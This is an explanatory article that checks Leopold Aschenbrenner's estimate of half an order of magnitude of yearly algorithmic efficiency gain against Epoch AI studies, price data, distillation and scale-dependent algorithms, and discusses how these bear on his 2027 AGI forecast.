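# Aschenbrenner's claim that AI algorithms gain half an order of magnitude in efficiency each year

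## The claim and the arithmetic that leads to 2027

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given level of performance. When it improves, developers can train a stronger system with the same computing power. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. He added this to the growth in computing power and concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system able to do the full job of an AI researcher or engineer.

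The essay became required reading in Silicon Valley, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026), and a month later Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund with the same name as the essay. The fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026. Then chip stocks fell, lenders made margin calls, and he had to sell most of the fund's public holdings at a discount. It still manages more than $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The losses are weak evidence for or against his claim about algorithms, because the fund was a leveraged bet on chip shares. He has not become more cautious, and in his latest investor letter he expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*).

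### The units

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set them in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of text. In post-training, developers shape how it answers and reasons, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in both stages. Aschenbrenner cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 in 2019 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4.

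Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. If a lab uses ten times as many operations and its algorithms become ten times as efficient, effective compute rises a hundredfold. Aschenbrenner measures these gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so his whole forecast is a short sum.

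Half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every log₁₀2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.6 years, or a little over seven months. Over four years the gain is 2 OOMs, so a model that once took a hundred machines would take one.

### Counting the OOMs

The first half of the sum covers the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for which Aschenbrenner counts 3.5 to 4 OOMs of extra training compute. The low end is slightly generous, since Epoch's figures give a factor of 2,000 there and he writes 3,000. He then adds 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency. At his trend rate, the four years between the two releases would add 2 OOMs. He goes as low as 1 because GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, and because OpenAI had reportedly finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, which leaves closer to two years of new algorithms to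 count.

The second half looks forward, from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot, no number | chatbot to agent, no number |

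Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, while admitting that the comparison is highly imperfect. If roughly 5 OOMs produced that jump, another 5 should produce a similar one, from a smart high-schooler to around the level of an expert with a doctorate.

The trend rates do not quite add up to his estimate. Compute and efficiency each growing by 0.5 OOM a year make 4 OOMs in four years, and his best guess is 5. Since his best guess for efficiency stays on trend, at 2 OOMs, the extra OOM has to come from compute. That requires 3 OOMs of compute growth, which he called plausible and tied to a rumoured cluster costing $100 billion or more, rather than the 2 OOMs he thought very likely. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 could make up much of the difference, because that period is nearer five years than four, but he counts only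 four.

The difference between 4 and 5 OOMs matters because 4 is below even Aschenbrenner's lowest estimate of the GPT-2 to GPT-4 jump, while 5 is well within his range. He describes the forecast as "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines", but by his own numbers, another jump of that size requires compute to grow faster than its trend.

To illustrate the total, Aschenbrenner writes that if OpenAI took three months to train GPT-4, a leading lab could train an equally good model in a minute by 2027. Three months is about 130,000 minutes. A 100,000-fold speed-up would reduce that to 1.3 minutes, so his example holds at 5 OOMs. At 4 OOMs, training would take 13 minutes. Most of the speed-up comes from the far larger cluster. With the efficiency gain alone, training on the original machines would take about 22 hours. In practice, nobody could spread one training run across so many chips,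 and in a footnote Aschenbrenner suggests imagining 1,440 such models trained in a day instead.

### Why unhobbling stays out of the sum

Aschenbrenner divides algorithmic progress into two kinds. The first, "within-paradigm" improvements, produces a better base model (the model after pre-training) for the same compute. If a new architecture matches the old performance with a tenth of the FLOP, it counts as 1 order of magnitude (OOM), which he can add directly to the OOMs from hardware.

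Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. Models once had to answer hard mathematics problems without working through them. Prompting them to reason step by step required little extra training and made them much better at mathematics. He also includes training on human preferences, tools such as a web browser, longer inputs, and "scaffolding", which is software that has a model plan, attempt and criticise its work in turn. On SWE-bench, a set of real software-engineering problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% unaided and 14–23% inside the agent software Devin.

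Aschenbrenner does quote compute equivalents for single techniques. Step-by-step reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on mathematics, and human raters judged a small model trained on their preferences to be as good as a model over 100 times its size without that training. A survey by Epoch AI found gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks. These figures can't be combined into one number because each applies to a particular kind of task. A scratchpad worth an OOM in algebra, for example, may be worth nothing for recalling a date. Aschenbrenner says it is hard to put these gains on the same scale as the rest, and he leaves them out of his graph of effective compute. Some summaries of the essay give unhobbling 0.5 OOM a year as well, but he gives no rate and says only that its gains are of at least roughly similar magnitude to the other two.

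The largest item he leaves out of the total is thinking time. In 2024 a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which he equates to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play had substituted for 1 OOM of training compute. He reasons that if language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking might be worth 3 OOMs of pre-training, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He therefore intends the 5 OOMs to understate the change, and his case for an AI coworker rather than a cleverer chatbot depends heavily on the part of the forecast that has no numbers.

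The two categories overlap. Aschenbrenner classes longer inputs as unhobbling, but in the same passage he calls them "effectively a large compute efficiency gain".

### The evidence from prices

Aschenbrenner supports the 0.5 OOM figure with two Epoch studies of training, one on image recognition and one on language models. Leading labs had stopped publishing their efficiency gains, so for recent years he used the publicly listed price of using the models.

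GPT-4 cost about the same at release as GPT-3 had. GPT-4 was priced at $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output, while GPT-3 was $60 for both. Aschenbrenner uses these prices to roughly estimate the gain from better algorithms. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide compute between a bigger model and more data, a model's parameters should grow by half as many OOMs as its effective compute. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameters, so GPT-4 should have been much more expensive to run than GPT-3. If it was not, better algorithms must have offset about half the OOMs of growth in effective compute. He calls the calculation very naive, with reason, since OpenAI sets its prices and they may differ from its costs.

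GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4, cost six times less for input and four times less for output. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 85 times less than the original GPT-4 for input and 57 times less for output. It scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one broad test of knowledge and about level with GPT-4 on tests of reasoning.

His most dramatic example is the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, which he estimates fell by nearly 3 OOMs in under two years. He assumes a 30-fold drop from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, well below the price ratio, in case Flash uses more tokens. He assumes another 20-fold drop from Google's earlier model Minerva to GPT-4. Multiplying the two gives 600, which he rounds up to 1,000. The drop from Minerva to GPT-4 is odd evidence for better base models, since much of Minerva's cost came from answering each question 64 times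 and taking the most common answer.

Aschenbrenner warns that these figures are all for inference, the running of a finished model, and "may or may not correspond" to gains in training. He adds that one improvement often helps with both, for example by reducing the number of parameters a model needs. The distinction is standard, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency as the compute needed either to train or to run a model of a given performance.

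The price of Gemini 1.5 Flash is very weak evidence of what it would cost to reach the same performance from scratch. Google made Flash by distillation, which transfers a larger model's most essential knowledge and skills to a smaller one, as Hassabis (2024) explained in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*. Flash is cheap to run partly because Google had already paid to train the larger 1.5 Pro.

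Prices also fall when sellers accept thinner margins. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and attributes the drop to competition as well as efficiency.

In *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which accounts for reasoning models that are cheap per token but use many tokens. They estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. To exclude profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition should keep prices close to cost. They kept only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price,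 and divided out the falling price of hardware.

The remaining yearly gain was 3.2 times on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 3.3 times on a mathematics benchmark, or almost exactly 0.5 OOM. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9, so the data are compatible with anything from under 0.2 to about 0.9 OOM a year. Across all open-weight models, the gain drops to 1.9 times in mathematics and 0.85 times in science, meaning that the cost of a given science score rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models were aiming at different goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold gain describes the best-value models on the market, not open models in general.

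*The Price of Progress* also uses "algorithmic" broadly, to include better training data and distillation. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation is the main explanation of the threefold gain. A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, because after the first boost small models improve only in step with the large ones. Byrnes replied with the example of one developer distilling an older frontier model into 100 billion parameters and another distilling a newer, better one into 40 billion. The two small models may score the same, but the second is much cheaper to run. The price of a fixed score therefore keeps falling as long as the frontier models keep improving.

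Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument, though he does not measure how much of the fall in prices comes from distillation and says he is far from expert. If he is right, part of that fall comes from ever larger training runs, and anyone who added it to the growth in compute would count the same progress twice. Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOM does not depend on the price data, so the objection weakens his supporting evidence more than his claim.

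*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the 3.2-fold inference estimate is close to the rate for pre-training, and treats the two measurements as agreeing. Byrnes considers much the same match but thinks the similar numbers have different explanations. The match is weak evidence of agreement because the inference estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8, which is consistent with many training rates.

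### The hedges

Aschenbrenner writes confidently but lists several ways the forecast could fail. He takes most seriously the "data wall", the point at which labs run out of new text to train on. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contains about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the returns fall to almost nothing after about 16 passes. He writes that without something new, labs would plateau despite their enormous investments.

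He expected them to find something new, most likely by having models generate their own training material or practise on problems until they succeed. He cited AlphaGo as a precedent, a Go program that first imitated human experts and then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself. He thought success might even push progress above the trend, so he treated data as a source of large uncertainty in both directions.

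Aschenbrenner concedes that efficiency gains get harder to find once researchers have made the easiest ones. But he argues that spending on the search is growing fast, and that with clusters this expensive, a threefold saving is worth tens of billions of dollars. Because gains have been steady for more than a decade, he puts the burden of proof on those who expect a sudden halt. The upper end of his range, 3 OOMs, allows for a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He very roughly estimates the gain from such a breakthrough at tenfold.

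He does not expect the pace to last. He argues that spending cannot keep multiplying once a cluster costs a noticeable share of national income, that chips can specialise for AI only once, and that most of the suitable talent will already work in the field by the end of the decade. He expects a "slow slog" from the early 2030s, and if the rapid gains before then have not produced AGI, he thinks it could be a long way off.

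## How fast efficiency has improved

The two Epoch AI studies behind Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year (about 3.2 times) both estimate a yearly gain of somewhat under threefold. Later estimates, which mostly cover models released since 2023, range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because researchers disagree about how to measure progress and partly because they count different things as algorithmic progress.

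### Image recognition

The simplest way to measure efficiency is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute later models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer operations to match that score. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, a gain of about 0.23 OOM a year, which is less than half of Aschenbrenner's rate.

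The 44-fold figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, or about 0.6 OOM a year. They also thought their method understated progress, because it counts only gains made after somebody has built a system with the ability in question, which leaves out any savings that made AlexNet possible.

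The estimate also depends on the choice of target. Older designs can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But an older design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, estimates made this way can vary about tenfold depending on the benchmark and threshold.

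In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the image study that Aschenbrenner cites, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet results instead of using a single threshold. This let them divide progress between compute, data and algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, or 0.40 OOM a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to 0.9 to 0.14 OOM a year.

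### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to text. They collected about 231 models whose developers, or they themselves, had tested them on passages from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The measure of performance is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law:

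L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor on the loss, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. They shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β.

Ho and colleagues accounted for better algorithms by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time. A model with N parameters built t years after the reference date performs like a model from that date with N × e^(g_N·t) parameters, and its effective data grow by a factor of e^(g_D·t). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (g_N + g_D) years. They then looked for the values that best reproduced the recorded losses.

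The paper estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It compared about 90 versions of the model by how well each predicted results held back from the fit. Pooling the ten best gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The paper also found no strong evidence that progress sped up partway through, though it says its method could easily miss a modest change.

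A halving time of 8.4 months is 0.43 OOM a year, so Aschenbrenner's 0.5 rounds both of his sources up. Over four years, the two studies imply 1.6 to 1.7 OOMs rather than his 2, a small difference compared with the uncertainty. The interval for language models runs from 0.25 to 0.8 OOM a year, or 1 to 3.2 OOMs over four years. This is close to the 1 to 3 OOMs he gives for the period to 2027, though he usually quotes a single rate. A later recalculation on updated data, which Epoch AI lists, gives a wider interval, from a 1.5- to 64-fold gain a year, or about 0.2 to 1.8 OOMs.

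### Can the data separate algorithms from compute?

Ho and colleagues warn that developers tended to adopt better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to estimate how much each contributed. They also point out that they never observed an efficiency gain as large as their trend implies. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a gain of about 22,000 times, but no pair of models in their data shows even 10,000.

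Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that Ho and colleagues wrongly assume all labs have equally good algorithms at any given moment. Some labs are ahead, and a lab's choice of how much compute and data to use depends partly on how good its algorithms are. This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the labs with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if labs with better algorithms use less data because they can stay ahead without more.

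Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. He says not to take the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed labs differ.

He also makes a first guess at the actual bias. In experiments that held the algorithm fixed, other researchers found a data exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. A fit that underestimates the benefit of more data needs more "effective" data to explain each year's improvement, so by this comparison they overstate progress about ninefold. Dividing their whole estimate by nine would cut it from 0.43 OOM a year to 0.05.

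The ninefold figure is probably much too large. The experiments estimated β with the floor E in the formula, while Ho and colleagues' preferred fit sets E to zero. When losses level off towards a floor, a formula without one has to fit a flatter curve, which gives a small exponent even without selection bias. The estimated effect of time shrinks in about the same proportion, so the rate of progress, which is the ratio of the two, should hardly change. Ho and colleagues report that putting E back did not change their halving times. Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

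A direct comparison of two models also suggests a rate well above 0.05 OOM a year. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less, as Byrnes recounts in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 is about 0.29 OOM a year, near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' original interval. This estimate doesn't depend on a fitted curve, but it comes from only one pair of models, and the factor of 100 includes better data and better use of the chips.

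Whitfill's general point still holds, because nobody knows the direction or strength of the selection effect. In a later estimate listed by Epoch AI, he and two co-authors put the improvement at a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

### Estimates from newer models

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and measure only how well models predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers newer models and broader abilities. Individual benchmarks are little help over long periods because models soon score close to 100%, so the paper combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

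They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in a simple way:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Compute and algorithms usually improve together, so k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes that a single developer had trained with the same recipe, where only compute changes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the factor was 9.

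The estimate of k is the weak point because only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The first two give efficiency gains of 5× and 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no firm reason to leave it out. Without it, the main estimate would be 4× to 5× a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOM. That is above the older estimates but well inside their intervals.

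Other methods give very different estimates from the same data. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7 or 3.5 times a year. This is probably too low, because larger models also tend to have better algorithms, so the method attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20 times a year. Given this spread, the central figure of 6 is a reasonable but imprecise summary of the evidence.

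The highest published figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Scher applied Hernandez and Brown's approach to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope of each line gives the yearly reduction in compute. A weighted average of the slopes came to about 60 times a year, and the median to 16. After allowing for other evidence, he settled on 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

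Each of these lines has only a few models on it, and Epoch AI notes that one of them implies a 30,000-fold saving a year. An example from the Rosetta Stone study shows how such extreme rates arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. The difference is probably due to one of the two companies using its compute less efficiently, but treated as a trend, it would imply a saving of more than 200 million-fold a year. Such outliers pull up an average far more than a median, so Scher's median of 16 is a safer estimate than the average.

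The problem is worse because the leading American labs mostly do not publish how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it, often roughly. Scher's method selects the model that seems to have used the least, and sometimes that will be a model whose compute estimate is too low.

Scher's title refers to catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities. Developers who are catching up can distil a larger model into a smaller one, and the usual accounting counts only the smaller model's compute. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a saving of 1.5 orders of magnitude without any advance at the frontier. Aschenbrenner needs to know how far better algorithms will advance the best models, and a lab that already has the best model has nothing better to distil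 from. Scher's figure is therefore a poor replacement for the 0.5 in Aschenbrenner's sum, even if it is accurate for developers who are catching up.

Distillation is less of a problem for the Rosetta Stone study, which left out models known to be distilled. Including them lowered the estimated yearly efficiency gain only from 6-fold to about 5-fold. But labs often do not say when they have used distillation, so the main sample may still include some distilled models.

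Newer models may also look efficient because their developers trained them with particular benchmarks in mind. The same team tested for this by comparing benchmarks that the big labs report in their announcements with ones they do not. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though both kinds of benchmark could still reward skills that are easy to test, while progress elsewhere is slower.

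### Two informed guesses

Anson Ho is the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 studies. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, he reviewed the published estimates and called Whitfill's criticism of Ho's work "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess was that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he said the number could easily change. As one check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge. From this he calculated a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which is below his best guess.

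In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves "maybe ~4x/year", up from the 1.68 times a year that he cites from a 2020 paper by his team. He has access to figures that outsiders don't have, but he gives no data for the new estimate. The older figure matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling, so it is for image recognition.

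Amodei also includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the same chips, which a count of operations leaves out. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that this leads to double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips and can use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%, until its engineers bring the figure back up. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but an estimate of compute that assumes 60% use of all the new chips already includes that gain. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training these models than he does. Still, the possible overlap is a good reason not to combine Amodei's figure of 4 with a separate estimate of compute without adjusting for it.

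| Estimate | Models covered | Times a year | OOMs a year | Range in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 0.23 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.14–0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 0.43 | 0.25–0.8 |
| Amodei | Language, informal guess | 4 | 0.6 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language, mostly since 2023 | 6 or 9 | 0.8 or 0.95 | 0–1.7 |
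| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Language, with post-training | 10 | 1.0 | 0.3–1.7 |
| Scher, for MIRI | Language, catch-up only | 20 | 1.3 | 0.3–2.3 |

### Reasoning models and double counting

Progress may have sped up. The best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards on a version of the Rosetta Stone scale, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The scale measures capability, which also depends on compute, so this does not show that algorithms improved twice as fast. But the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

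In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg plotted benchmark scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's earlier models. They used this to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, the multiple was typically around 10, but it varied widely. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and reasoning barely helped on some tasks, such as guessing where someone took a photograph.

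Data on Anthropic's Claude models suggest that the gain came about equally from the new training and from letting the model think for longer. If the total gain is tenfold, each accounts for a factor of about three. Longer thinking moves some of the compute from training the model to using it, rather than making training more efficient, but it appears as an efficiency gain in a study that compares only training compute.

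Aschenbrenner would put nearly all of this under unhobbling. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study excludes it, so the study is the right kind of source for his figure of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Amodei also treats reasoning as a separate "paradigm" from the gains in his figure of 4 times a year. The newer benchmark studies include some of it because their scores come from finished models, and Anson Ho's figure of 10 times a year deliberately includes post-training.

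Much of the gap between estimates of threefold and tenfold a year could come from differences in definition. Anthropic's safety policy informally estimates a gain of 3 times a year from post-training alone, though Epoch AI says the policy gives no reasoning for the figure. Multiplying it by roughly 3 for pre-training gives 9. Reasoning models allow another rough calculation. Two years at 10 times a year is a gain of 100. If reasoning contributed a single tenfold step, the other improvements amount to tenfold over two years, or 0.5 OOM a year. Neither calculation is strong evidence, since the inputs are guesses and the tenfold step applies mainly to mathematics and science. But they show that someone can accept the higher estimates without thinking that Aschenbrenner's 0.5 was too low.

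The definition of efficiency matters when updating Aschenbrenner's forecast. At 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year, four years of better algorithms add 4 OOMs instead of 2, which raises his best guess for growth in effective compute by the end of 2027 from 5 OOMs to 7. The extra 2 OOMs would include much of the step from chatbot to agent, which he did not quantify. A forecaster who uses the higher rate therefore has to remove reasoning and other post-training gains from the "unhobbling" category to avoid counting them twice, leaving only gains from things like tools and agent software.

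## Whether the gains come from new algorithms, more compute or better data

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner treats gains in algorithmic efficiency and growth in compute as separate trends and adds them together. This makes sense if researchers keep finding new ideas at a steady rate and each idea saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Several researchers now doubt this. Some think most of the measured gain came from running two old ideas on ever more compute, and others credit better training data.

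### Two old ideas on more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023. They started with a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters), undid one improvement at a time, and measured how many times more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. This ratio is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain.

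The gains were small. Better placement of the steps that keep numbers inside the network stable raised efficiency 1.87 times, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) 1.67 times, and a newer way of encoding word order 1.44 times. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes gives 3.55 times, but when the team undid all four at once, the combined gain turned out to be only 1.33 times. This is probably because the parts of a modern design suit each other, so removing one does more damage than it would in an older model.

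Even replacing the whole modern Transformer with an LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017, reduced efficiency by only a factor of 7.9 at this scale. The team then added published estimates of the gains from better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The combined gain was a factor of 76, or less than 2 of the 4.3 OOMs they were trying to explain.

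They found most of the rest by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. For each design they fitted the formula

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated floor on the loss L. The exponent α, which determines how quickly more compute reduces the loss, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the exponents differ, no single number describes the Transformer's advantage. Setting the two formulas equal shows that it grows in proportion to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. An improvement like this is scale-dependent. A Transformer with the 2017 design had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements barely changed how well the design scales.

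The other large change that depends on scale is the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022. Under an earlier rule, a lab with ten times as much compute would make its model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla work showed that model size and data should grow at similar rates. The old rule did little harm in small runs but wasted more compute as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction using published formulas, without training models to test it.

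Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, the gains are as follows.

| Change | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 0.6 |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 0.4 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 3.5 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured in OOMs. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a higher total of 6,930-fold. The revised total amounts to a gain of 2.1 times a year, or about 0.32 OOM, and leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 unexplained. Better data or many small improvements might explain the rest.

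### Progress compared with what?

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, changing nothing except to use more compute. The lab's measured algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, because the efficiency gap between the two designs widens with scale. The rate is zero if the baseline is a "dense" Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, because the lab's design is twice as efficient at every scale.

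If compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, as in Aschenbrenner's own trend, and the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as compute to the power of 0.39, then its relative efficiency rises by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year without any new algorithms, which is about 40% of the yearly gain he attributes to algorithms.

Much of the measured trend would therefore stop if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) roughly estimates how much, using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rises about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rises 155-fold and doubles every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so the fixed-compute rate is far slower when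 measured from after the switch.

Even if compute keeps growing, the Transformer's increasing lead over the LSTM doesn't belong in Aschenbrenner's sum, because GPT-2 and GPT-4 are both Transformers. His compute row already includes the benefit of giving a Transformer more compute. Without the LSTM row, the gains in the table above multiply to 3.7 × 2.6, or about 1 OOM, the bottom of the 1 to 2 OOMs that Aschenbrenner allows for GPT-2 to GPT-4. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because GPT-4 used at least 600 times the compute assumed in the table, and Forethought puts the Chinchilla gain at tenfold or more for the largest runs.

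The example of the lab with zero progress is slightly oversimplified because it assumes that mixture of experts always saves a factor of two. Forethought cites later studies that estimate savings of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the gain still growing. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right, a real lab would have made some progress against dense Transformers, and that progress would also have depended on compute.

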